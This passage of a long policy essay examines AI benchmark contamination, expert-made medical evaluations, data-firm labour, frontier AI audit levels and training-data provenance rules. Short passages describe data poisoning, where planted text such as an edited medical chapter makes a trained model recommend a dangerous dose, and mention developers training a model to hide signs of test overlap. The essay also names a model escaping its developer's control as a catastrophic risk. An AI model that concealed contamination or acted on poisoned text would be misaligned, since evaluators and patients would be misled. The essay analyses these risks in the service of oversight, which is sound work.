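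Astra's 61-point drop doesn't by itself measure the effect of overlap, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. To check, researchers could give both versions to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the new version, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop. Whatever the cause, Astra did far better than its predecessor on flaws from that summer, which is more useful to know than its perfect score.

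A test is new only to models whose training data ends before the questions appear, so the tester still needs to know that end date. The June ArXivMath questions were a problem because their date coincided with the end of the training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model's score of 97.6% is much easier to believe. New questions soon become old, so somebody has to keep paying for replacements, and changing the questions makes it hard to tell how much models have improved from year to year.

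The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a test. Developers can search for the string and leave out any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included something containing it. The large benchmark BIG-bench introduced the idea in 2022, and others copied it.

Canary strings work only if everyone cooperates. Someone who copies a question into a forum post may leave out the string, and a developer can ignore it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, could reproduce one. Google has chosen not to filter by the string and searches for the text of the test questions instead. A reply to the post from someone with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it also catches copies without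 the string. That seems right for questions Google knows about, but the string would help with tests it doesn't know about, so it makes sense to use both. A model's ability to reproduce a string does not necessarily mean it was trained on test questions, because people also quote canary strings in articles about testing that contain no test questions.

Outsiders can also look for signs of overlap in a model's behaviour, a technique called membership inference, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to hide such signs.

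### Tests that a developer pays for or can read

These protections weaken when the developer pays the tester. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI, and could read most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

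A developer that kept such a promise would still have the advantage. Having read the test, it could commission training exercises of the same kind, or release whichever version of its model scores best. A search of the training data would find no copied questions. An independent tester can reduce the advantage by keeping some questions secret from the developer and by disclosing who paid for the test and who has read it.

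Developers also write or repair tests themselves. OpenAI made the new version of ExploitBench. Anthropic says it had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test, and used one of its own models to grade the answers. The corrections may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't easily compare Anthropic's result with anyone else's.

A developer that runs its own tests also chooses the settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclaimer that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among different amounts of computing. Picking the best of several results can raise a score even when the test and the training data do not overlap. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its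 tests.

### How much disclosure is enough

A valid test sometimes requires almost no disclosure. Suppose an independent group writes 500 new medical questions, keeps them private and gives them once to a chatbot whose training has already ended. The score is a fair estimate of how the chatbot will do on similar questions, whatever is in the training data. The group only needs to know when training ended, including any later rounds.

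Developers still advertise scores on public tests, and those scores should come with figures showing how much of the test overlaps with the training data. Zhang and colleagues compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their results. Developers could choose their own tests and methods, but would have to publish overlap figures for each test. A useful disclosure would give the share of test questions found in the training data, how the developer searched for them, and separate scores for seen and unseen questions or for rewritten ones. Normally only the developer can search the data, so an outside auditor should repeat the search.

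Full access to the training data matters most for testing the claim that a model can solve problems unlike anything it has read. The test requires searching that data for paraphrases of the test questions, and the methods for doing so are still improving. Outsiders could run such a search on OLMo 3 because its training data is public. For a closed model, they could use the query tools that Shen and colleagues describe, if those tools found paraphrases as well as exact matches.

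Vincent's first premise therefore holds for the test but only partly for the training data, because testers need to know what the text contains but rarely whose it is. Anthropic's search for MMMU-Pro images came closest to tracing the data's origins, finding that the images had arrived mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of crawled documents. The author of one of those textbooks would still not know from this that her book was included.

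## New evaluation data: who makes it and who keeps the records

Vincent's second premise is that developers who get the questions and marks for a medical test from experts will end up with records of who did the work and on what terms. He sees an early sign of this in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health chatbots. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In April 2026 the company added HealthBench Professional, which tests how well chatbots help clinicians at work.

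### From the physicians to the score

The original HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by a language model. The physicians wrote the scoring guides, or rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion in a rubric is worth a positive or negative number of points, and that a reply either meets the criterion or doesn't.

Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant tells a chatbot that she has a headache and swollen hands. A physician might award 8 points for telling her to have her blood pressure checked that day, 4 for asking about her eyesight and 3 for using plain language, and deduct 5 for suggesting ibuprofen. If the chatbot tells her in plain language to have the check, but doesn't ask about her eyesight and suggests ibuprofen, it gets 8 + 3 − 5 = 6 points out of a possible 15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the conversations.

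GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to check the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. Usually two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

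Physicians did more of the work on HealthBench Professional. They supplied 15,079 conversations, from which OpenAI chose 525, and physicians reviewed the material in several stages, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. An AI model again marks the replies, and a reply loses about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians' own replies scored 43.7. The physicians had unlimited time and could search the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

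### What OpenAI has published about them

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who work in 49 languages and 26 specialties and have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. That is over twice as many reviews as in Vincent's hypothetical medical test. At his assumed half-hour per review and $200 an hour, they would have cost $70 million. The true cost may be far lower, since many reviews probably took only a few minutes. Even so, OpenAI evidently considered a large amount of expert judgment worth having, though no law required it.

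The same announcement gives no names, fees or contract terms, and doesn't explain how OpenAI found the physicians. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas used, 186 of the 262 physicians appear under anonymous codes.

| | Published | Probably held by OpenAI or a contractor | Possibly never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Numbers of physicians, countries, languages and specialties | Names, proof of licence, any payments | Ties to rival companies |
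| Work | Rubrics and anonymous verdicts | Who wrote each criterion, and the 14,554 conversations that OpenAI left out | Reasons for each verdict |
| Terms | No contract terms in the announcement | Contracts | Whether each physician understood every later use |

The gaps matter for research as well as for credit. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians judge differently within their own specialty. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had judged, which a language model had sorted by field. They found no effect, but warned that the guess was too rough to rule one out. The anonymous codes did let them measure how lenient each physician was, and differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Listing a specialty beside each code would have made the specialty comparison much stronger without naming anyone. *WHBench*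 (2026), a test on women's health, publishes its panel's qualifications and years of experience.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, discloses more about the labour but no more about the people who did it. 141 physicians produced 2,500 cases, spending 8 to 16 hours on each and another 2 to 4 checking it, for a total of 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The work cost roughly 1.6 million yuan, an average of a little over 40 yuan (about $6) an hour. The paper gives its total only as an order of magnitude, so the hourly figure could be well off, but it is far below $200.

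The ClinConsensus team has files that trace the cases to their sources and physicians, but withholds them to protect privacy and restricted source data. It also treats its contracts with suppliers as commercially confidential. Vincent was right that making a test produces records, but an outsider cannot use either project's records to find out what a particular physician agreed to.

### Data firms

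Many developers leave recruitment to data firms. Surge and Scale hired thousands of people to write example answers and grade chatbots. Mercor, which began by matching engineers with technology companies, says that about 30,000 professionals now work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Verge and New York Magazine followed one of these workers, a former journalist they called Katya. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* carries the opening of the feature, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) has a longer account in Chinese. An AI interviewer questioned Katya about her CV. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were inventing requests to a chatbot, writing ideal answers, and listing the criteria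 that made those answers ideal. Managers never said whose model the work was for, referring only to "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it within days.

Mercor could therefore identify who wrote a given rubric, but Katya could not have told a future employer which model she had worked on. She used a false name because she feared retaliation.

Pay varies widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings for bilingual experts that started at $10 an hour, and Katya first saw copywriting work advertised from $45. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that specialised professionals can get $100 or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering lawyers $400. These are advertised rates, and a good hourly rate is worth less when the work can end after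 two days.

Monitoring software tracks contractors' time, and a Mercor spokeswoman said it also stops them from using AI to critique AI, which some had done, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). *Evaluation Data Leverage* had predicted close surveillance for this reason, since comparing a chatbot with a human expert is worthless if the expert's answer came from a chatbot. The monitoring log is in effect a provenance record, kept by the firm, that provides evidence that a person did the work.

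Such records can also hurt the people they describe. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's data through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and one lawsuit covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, says the attackers reportedly took several terabytes of data, possibly including sensitive personal and professional information. These allegations have not yet been tested in court, but they give experts a good reason to ask what a data firm will store about them and for how long.

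Ownership terms are rarely public. A client that pays for secret test questions will usually want all the rights to them. Some projects have asked contractors to upload work they did in earlier jobs, which may belong to someone else.

### Community projects

The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a website where people can write test questions and criteria and publish how different models performed. A midwife who thinks chatbots give poor advice on breastfeeding can write a test herself without waiting for a developer to commission one. Vincent compares projects like this to the volunteer groups that maintain Wikipedia's articles on a subject, and data firms to a private version of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites.

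A public project can show who proposed a question and who changed it later. The contributor can see how people use her question and point to it as her own work, which Katya could not do. But a name beside a question doesn't prove that its author is a midwife, or that she wrote it without a chatbot's help. Checking would cost money and require some of the personal documents that Mercor collects. Public questions also quickly become less useful as tests, because developers can train on them.

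The other difficulty is pay. Volunteers need spare time, so an unpaid test may reflect the views of people who can afford to work for free. Mushkani's proposed ledger would combine community control with payment, but it has not been tried. Reporters and researchers have studied data firms much more closely than community evaluation, so there is little evidence of how community contributors fare.

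Community projects could at least cover work that developers have little interest in testing. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that public tests of AI agents covered 208 of 923 American occupations, including 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. An occupation counted as covered if one of its tasks had five test prompts. Mercor sells the work that would fill these gaps, so it has an interest in pointing them out, but the gaps are hard to dispute when the standard for coverage is so low.

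### Guilds, unions and trusts

An expert who dislikes Mercor's terms can turn down the job, but Mercor can hire someone else. Vincent would like experts to negotiate together. A union would bargain over pay and conditions. A data trust would hold rights or data for its members and have a duty to act in their interest. Vincent's data guild, a professional body, would also set standards, settle disagreements about quality and keep its own records of who did what.

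Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make the economic argument in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Information is costly to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and leaves most of the profit to whoever can gather information on a large scale. If producers negotiated through a body they trusted, they could ask for a fee and also for limits on later uses, reports from the developer and future payments. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that developers would gain too, because people give better information when they have a stake in the result.

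*Evaluation Data Leverage* argues that organised experts could make it practically impossible to measure how well AI does in their field, and that they would have the most leverage just after a launch, when a company needs evidence for its claims. This seems too hopeful for a guild of physicians. OpenAI needed 262 physicians out of the millions in the world, so it could still recruit enough if nine in ten refused to take part.

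A guild's approval may be harder to replace than its members' labour. If hospitals trusted a chatbot test more when a society of obstetricians had endorsed it, the society could refuse to endorse any test without a record of its contributors, their pay and the permitted uses. A developer could not get around that requirement by hiring individual obstetricians, but the society would have to turn away sponsors who wanted easier terms.

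Experts also need to know what their work is for. The same question can be used to test a model or train it, so someone in Katya's position can't tell when she has bargaining power over a test. Telling workers the client's name and the project's purpose might help them more at first than a higher pay rate.

Sellers who agree on prices may count as a cartel under American law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Contractors who boycotted a data firm could also be found to have broken antitrust law. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore ask governments for "safe harbor" rules that would define what joint ventures of information producers may legally do. They accept that their plan deliberately gives sellers market power,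 but argue that otherwise a few AI companies would have nearly all of it.

A boycott could also block evaluations that the public needs. A guild that could stop physicians from working for OpenAI could also stop them from working with a university team investigating whether ChatGPT harms patients. One remedy would be to exempt independent safety research from any boycott and set a low fee for it.

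Guilds can also shut people out. A body that admitted only senior specialists would have excluded the fertility nurses on WHBench's panel, and one run from a rich country might undervalue physicians who know how to treat patients without a scanner nearby. Portable records would help, because a physician could show a new client that she had judged 2,000 chatbot replies even if she had left the guild or the data firm. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that proof of human work should be portable, respect privacy and protect workers' bargaining power.

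### When a test becomes training material

Vincent expected old tests to become training material, and some evaluation work already has. OpenAI (2026) said in January that feedback from physicians who evaluated its models had "directly informed model training".

A rubric is especially easy to reuse. With the one for the pregnant woman with a headache, for example, a developer can have its model write many replies to her message and an AI grader score each one. The reply that recommended ibuprofen gets 40%, and the same reply without that recommendation gets 11 points out of 15, or 73%. Training then makes replies like the higher-scoring one more likely. Four criteria that a physician wrote once can thus influence the model through thousands of attempts.

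Her record does not have to go with them, because the training software uses the woman's message, the criteria and the points, and works just as well without the code that identifies the author. To keep the connection, the developer would have to store a contributor code and the permitted uses with every item, and list which items went into each training run. The contract would also need a separate clause on training, perhaps with a second fee. Some benchmarks credit question writers as authors of a paper, but that doesn't show which models developers later trained on their questions.

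ClinConsensus shows that a test can come with terms of use without naming the people who wrote it. Researchers can get the full set of cases if they agree to use it only for non-commercial work. Anyone can download 900 of the cases with their rubrics, but the download doesn't identify the physicians who wrote them.

Reuse also makes a score harder to interpret. If the same physicians guide a model's training and write the test, the model may do well partly because it has learned their preferences, even if it never saw a test question. A search for overlapping text would not detect this advantage over rival models. Showing that OpenAI's scores have this problem would require comparing them with scores on rubrics written by physicians who had no part in the training.

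### Machine-checked answers and AI graders

Experts will have little bargaining power if developers can do without them. In mathematics, developers increasingly can, because a computer can check that every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from the ones before. A mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, but nobody needs to know who wrote the proof to trust it. Programmers can likewise run code to see whether it works, though somebody has to write the checks properly, as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified show.

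Some calculations in physics are similar, because other people can repeat them to see who is right when a model's answer differs from an expert's. A reference solution may be wrong even if a qualified person wrote it and its origin is fully recorded. Experts are still useful for choosing the problems and resolving disputes, which takes far fewer of them than marking every answer.

It is also taking experts longer to find tasks that models can't do. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, in The Information, reports that a linguist used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but found one or two with GPT-5 in 2025. Fewer experts will be able to find such tasks, though those who still can may earn more.

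In medicine, AI graders have taken over much of the marking. The ClinConsensus team trained a small grader on physicians' verdicts and tested it on 82,500 new ones. Its agreement with two groups of physicians was 0.844 and 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772. The grader could replace physicians in judging replies, the task that produced its training data.

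But it could not replace them as the standard, and graders without that training can differ widely from it. GPT-5.1 graded replies as meeting 36.9% of the ClinConsensus criteria, while the two groups of physicians put the figure at 51.0% and 54.3%. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, had two AI models grade a medical system built by their employer, TietAI, on HealthBench Professional. It scored 62.7 with OpenAI's grader and 65.9 with Google's. When they had earlier shortened the system's replies, its score rose with OpenAI's grader and fell with Google's. Only clinicians can say whether the shorter replies were better for patients, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend having them judge a sample.

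Software can also write rubrics. *GAPS* (2025) generates them from clinical guidelines, and criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted criteria without giving a clear reason. A generated rubric can cite the guideline behind each criterion, so its provenance may be better than that of a physician's rubric, but no physician is asked or paid to write it. Guidelines also don't cover every patient, and they include little on how to explain a risk to someone who is frightened.

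The argument for doing without experts therefore fails where a good answer depends on circumstances and people can reasonably disagree about it, as in much of medicine, law, teaching and social work. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement between physicians, so better-written cases would help a little. But 81.8% of the variation in verdicts came from neither the physician nor the criterion, and a case's specialty and wording did little to predict where physicians would disagree, so a test designer has to ask several physicians about each case to find those disagreements.

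Most medical work mixes both kinds of question. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), gives AI agents 100 tasks in simulated patient records. Software checks whether the agent changed the record correctly, and rubrics cover its reasoning and notes. Developers can automate the first part and will probably need fewer physicians for the second. McGurk and Khachaturov expect licensed professionals to keep some protection, because the law often requires a person to answer for a decision. That requirement protects physicians who sign prescriptions, but it doesn't oblige developers to hire physicians to grade a chatbot's answers.

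## Audit: what inspectors are asked to check

Vincent's third premise is that careful records will spread from tests to training data, and auditors are one way this could happen. A company that lets outsiders check its safety work has to show them some of its private files. An auditor who already has a security pass and a confidentiality agreement could also ask where the physician's chapter on high blood pressure came from. But auditors check what a law, contract or standard requires, and the main plans for auditing advanced AI focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

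### Four levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for such audits. Outside auditors would verify what the developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how far to trust an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | Access to training data |
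|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Company statements about the training process |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents and interviews with staff | Subsets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Also the model's internal numbers and any process or decision the auditors want to examine | Yes |
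| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Yes |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the auditor would be taking the company's word for most of what happened during training. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, auditors assume that the company may be cheating and look for secret training runs as well as honest mistakes.

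Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the two higher levels were not yet achievable but might be during 2027 with enough investment. At AAL-1, an auditor would learn about the training data mainly from what the company's staff chose to put in writing. AAL-2 would add only subsets of the data, though one version of the paper lists training data only at AAL-4.

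Giving evaluators access to even a subset of training data would be progress. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" got such access, and the AI Evaluator Forum was still asking for it in an open letter in October.

### Reasons to look at the training data

The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. Some of these risks give an auditor a reason to examine the training data.

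The most promising check for provenance is the one for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where a crawler will find it, so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Suppose someone edits a copy of the physician's chapter to recommend a dangerous dose. An auditor would want to know which website the copy came from, when the crawler saved it and who could have changed it. Those facts are a large part of a provenance record. The auditor wouldn't need to know whether the physician or her publisher agreed to the copying, because a poisoned document is equally dangerous with or without a licence.

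The paper mentions data poisoning only in passing, and its proposals do not mention copyright. Its discussion of protecting intellectual property is about the developer's property. It lists proprietary training data among the sensitive assets that an auditor could leak, along with the model and its security documents. It uses "provenance" for the history of models and computing, for example in proposals for cryptographic proof that a company used its chips for the training runs it declared.

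Their one request for consent is that developers promise not to keep an auditor's test questions or train on them without the auditor's explicit consent. The physician never got to give or refuse such permission. Auditors are more likely to get that choice because they negotiate a contract before handing anything over.

The plan seems to omit authors' rights because it focuses on severe harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and had done very significant harm. Their example of a minor incident is a machine-learning book with made-up citations. By that standard, one physician's missing credit would not count either, although unlicensed copying of millions of works might.

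They also leave out broad social changes, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, though they don't oppose audits of them. They say someone could accept the rest of their plan and prefer a different scope. So the assurance levels could apply to claims about data, but somebody would have to include those claims in the audit's scope.

### What American states require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In these annual audits, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the framework it must publish for managing catastrophic risks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). These are risks that a model will contribute to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons,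 carrying out attacks on its own or escaping its developer's control.

Copying a textbook without permission is not a catastrophic risk in this sense. An audit could still cover training data if the company's framework mentioned it. For instance, if a developer promised to remove instructions for making nerve agents from its training text, the auditor would need to see the filter's logs and perhaps a sample of the text that passed through it. But the auditor could check this without finding out who had written any of the text.

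A developer could also include a promise in its framework about where its data comes from, but it has little reason to, because the promise would give the auditor one more thing to find fault with. Audits that check companies against their own promises generally have this weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that verification is worth little if a company claims only something trivial, such as having thought about safety before a launch, and they want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

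The law also requires public reports on new models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these reports include the languages a model supports, its intended uses, the results of tests for catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in those tests. An author could not learn from these items whether the developer had used her work.

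She could not enforce the law herself in any case. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits don't begin until January 2028, so nobody yet knows how auditors will interpret their instructions.

The two California measures on auditors were also introduced for other reasons. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify the safety of AI models. Such rules can make auditors more trustworthy, which would help if they later examined data, but the rules alone do not give auditors a reason to ask who wrote a text or what its publisher allowed.

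### Rules that name the origin of data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes much closer to what Vincent wants. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices. Developers of these systems must have appropriate practices for managing their training, validation and test data. These practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected.

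For example, the developer of the software that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays would have to know which hospitals supplied the 10,000 images and whether they had taken them for patient care or research. The same duty covers the 2,000 images set aside for testing, so on this point the law treats training data and test data alike.

Article 10 is meant to make systems accurate and fair. If every image came from one hospital with one type of scanner, the software might fail elsewhere, and a record of origin would reveal the problem. The article doesn't require the developer to credit the radiologists or ask them for permission. Patients' rights over their scans come mainly from data protection law. Still, a developer that has recorded the original purpose of each scan has some of the information it needs to work out whether a new use is lawful.

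A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their health, so Article 10 would not normally apply to the physician's chapter. Other parts of the Act require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the provenance of their training data, and to publish a summary of that data.

Article 10 was originally due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

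Companies anywhere can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. One of its controls is for an organisation to define and document a process for recording the provenance of the data in its AI systems throughout the data's life. An outside certifier can then check whether the process exists and whether staff follow it.

A certificate is weaker evidence than it may sound. The standard covers how the company is managed, so a certifier may look at a few examples without tracing the whole training collection. A company can also leave out a control if it justifies the decision. Even complete records don't guarantee consent, since they may show that the company copied a book from a pirate site. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, but its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data only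 in broad categories, so the public learned little from whatever records the certifier saw.

The same is true of most of these arrangements, because they produce records for different readers:

| Arrangement | Who sees the detailed records | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose them | Auditors; the full audit report goes to the board, executives and sometimes regulators | A summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions |
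| Article 10 | The developer, authorities that ask and, for some products, an outside assessor | No general right to see the records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company and its certifier | Usually news of the certificate |

The physician does not appear in the middle column. An auditor could find her chapter, confirm its source and note that the licence was missing, but the physician would learn of these findings only if someone put them in the public summary or a regulator took up the case.

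### What outside testers can't find out

Outside researchers don't always need a developer's cooperation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report about the social effects of their models with what others publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, including research papers and leaderboards. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies'.

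The researchers looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. They scored the detail of the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3. For bias, the scale works roughly like this:

- 0: the report doesn't mention any evaluation.
- 1: the developer says that it checks for bias.
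- 2: the developer gives a score on a named test but little about the method.
- 3: the developer explains the test well enough for readers to understand the result.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Reports that industry developers published at release averaged only 0.56. Third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven subjects, but part of the gap comes from how the researchers selected and scored their sources. They searched for outside studies on each subject and kept only the peer-reviewed papers. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out, while an outside paper about bias was not marked down for leaving out carbon emissions. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, not how good its methods are.

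Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the people who prepare data and moderate content. For the 33 models released between April and September 2025, the average score for labour was zero. Third parties had also published almost nothing on labour, though they were much stronger on other subjects.

The reason is that outside researchers lack access to some of the information. They can test a chatbot for bias by sending it thousands of questions that differ only in the patient's name or sex and comparing the answers, but they can't learn from its answers how many people labelled the training data, in which countries, or for what pay. Reuel and colleagues also class data provenance as something only the developer can report with authority. They did not score it separately, so their study is indirect evidence about provenance.

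Suppose a developer trains a model on a licensed copy of the physician's chapter, then repeats the training with a pirated copy. If the words are the same and nothing else changes, the calculations will be the same and produce identical models. Testing a model's answers might show that it had learned from the chapter, but could not show whether the copy was licensed.

Even the developer may not know the answer. In an interview for the study, someone at a company described trying to work out a model's environmental impact when some computing suppliers would not give the postcode of their data centres. A developer that buys text from a broker may have the same difficulty finding out where the broker got it.

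The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental effects because they didn't want to look bad. Consistent with this, reporting on environmental effects fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that developers could do it. Ten people can't represent the whole industry, and few came from outside Europe and North America. But if developers will stop publishing figures they know how to produce, better record-keeping alone is unlikely to make them publish where their data came from.

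### Whether to widen safety audits

The best argument for adding checks on data origin to safety audits is that both require much of the same expensive preparation. Before an auditor sees any training data, the auditor and the developer have to agree on confidentiality, set up a secure place to work and find staff who can explain the files. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to do this, including "clean rooms", where people can study sensitive files without taking them away. Auditors checking data origin could use the same room as safety auditors.

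The extra work could be modest if auditors took a sample. Suppose they picked 300 documents at random and asked the developer for the source and terms of each. If fewer than 99% of the documents in the whole collection had such a record, the chance that all 300 would have one is less than

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If all 300 sampled documents had records, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the collection did. At two hours a document and $200 an hour, the check would cost $120,000, or 12% of the price of a $1 million AAL-2 audit. The auditors would have to choose the documents themselves, because a developer could easily prepare a well-documented subset. They would also need a separate sample of books, which might be a tiny share of the documents but the subject of most of the legal claims.

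This would establish only that the records existed. Checking whether they were accurate would cost more, and safety auditors may not know how. Suppose a data broker shows a licence allowing "text and data mining for research", but the developer has used the text in a commercial chatbot. Whether the licence covers that use could depend on the country, the rest of the contract and whether the publisher owned the rights. Expertise in a safety field such as biological weapons does not help an auditor answer these questions.

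Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to combine specialists from different organisations, and name law firms as possible providers. Their proposed accreditation scheme includes specialist qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so it could add one in data rights. Finding independent lawyers might be harder, since firms experienced in AI and copyright may have developers or publishers as clients.

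The stronger objection is that widening an audit could make it worse at assessing safety. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They rarely get more than a few weeks with a new model, and sometimes only days. An auditor who spends two of those days on licences has two fewer to test whether the model can help someone attack a hospital's computers. A long list of extra duties also encourages auditors to tick boxes, a problem Brundage and colleagues see in financial auditing.

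Developers might also become less willing to open their files. Reuel and colleagues think that standard forms for describing datasets are little used partly because developers worry about revealing unlawful uses of data. A company that would let a safety auditor search its training text for nerve agents might refuse if the same auditor had to list every unlicensed book. Where audits are voluntary, safety auditors could lose access if they also had to check for copyright problems.

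Separate teams would reduce these problems. The safety team could work to its own timetable, while a data team with its own budget and legal advice used the same secure room and wrote a separate report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for information security, in which a specialist firm may do the work under its own contract as long as the lead auditor sees the findings. The two teams would need to discuss questions that concerned both, such as the poisoned copy of the chapter. The developer would still fear lawsuits, so a law or a customer would probably have to require the data audit.

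A smaller change would take almost no extra work. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditors left out and why. Auditors who didn't examine the origin of the training data could say so in one sentence of the public summary. A hospital choosing a chatbot would then know that the safety audit had not covered the chatbot's medical sources.

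## Provenance: what a record of origin contains and where it is lost

An auditor who wants to know where a chatbot's medical knowledge came from needs records of its training text's origin. Developers usually lose parts of those records long before an audit, as they copy, clean, translate and combine the text.

### What the record should contain

Suppose a nurse on a health forum answers a question about keeping insulin cool on a long flight. A complete provenance record for her answer would have six fields.

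| Field | Entry for the nurse's answer |
|---|---|
| Maker | Her username, and her real name if she gave it |
| Source | The address of the forum page and the archive that copied it |
| Date | When she wrote the answer, when she last edited it and when a crawler copied it |
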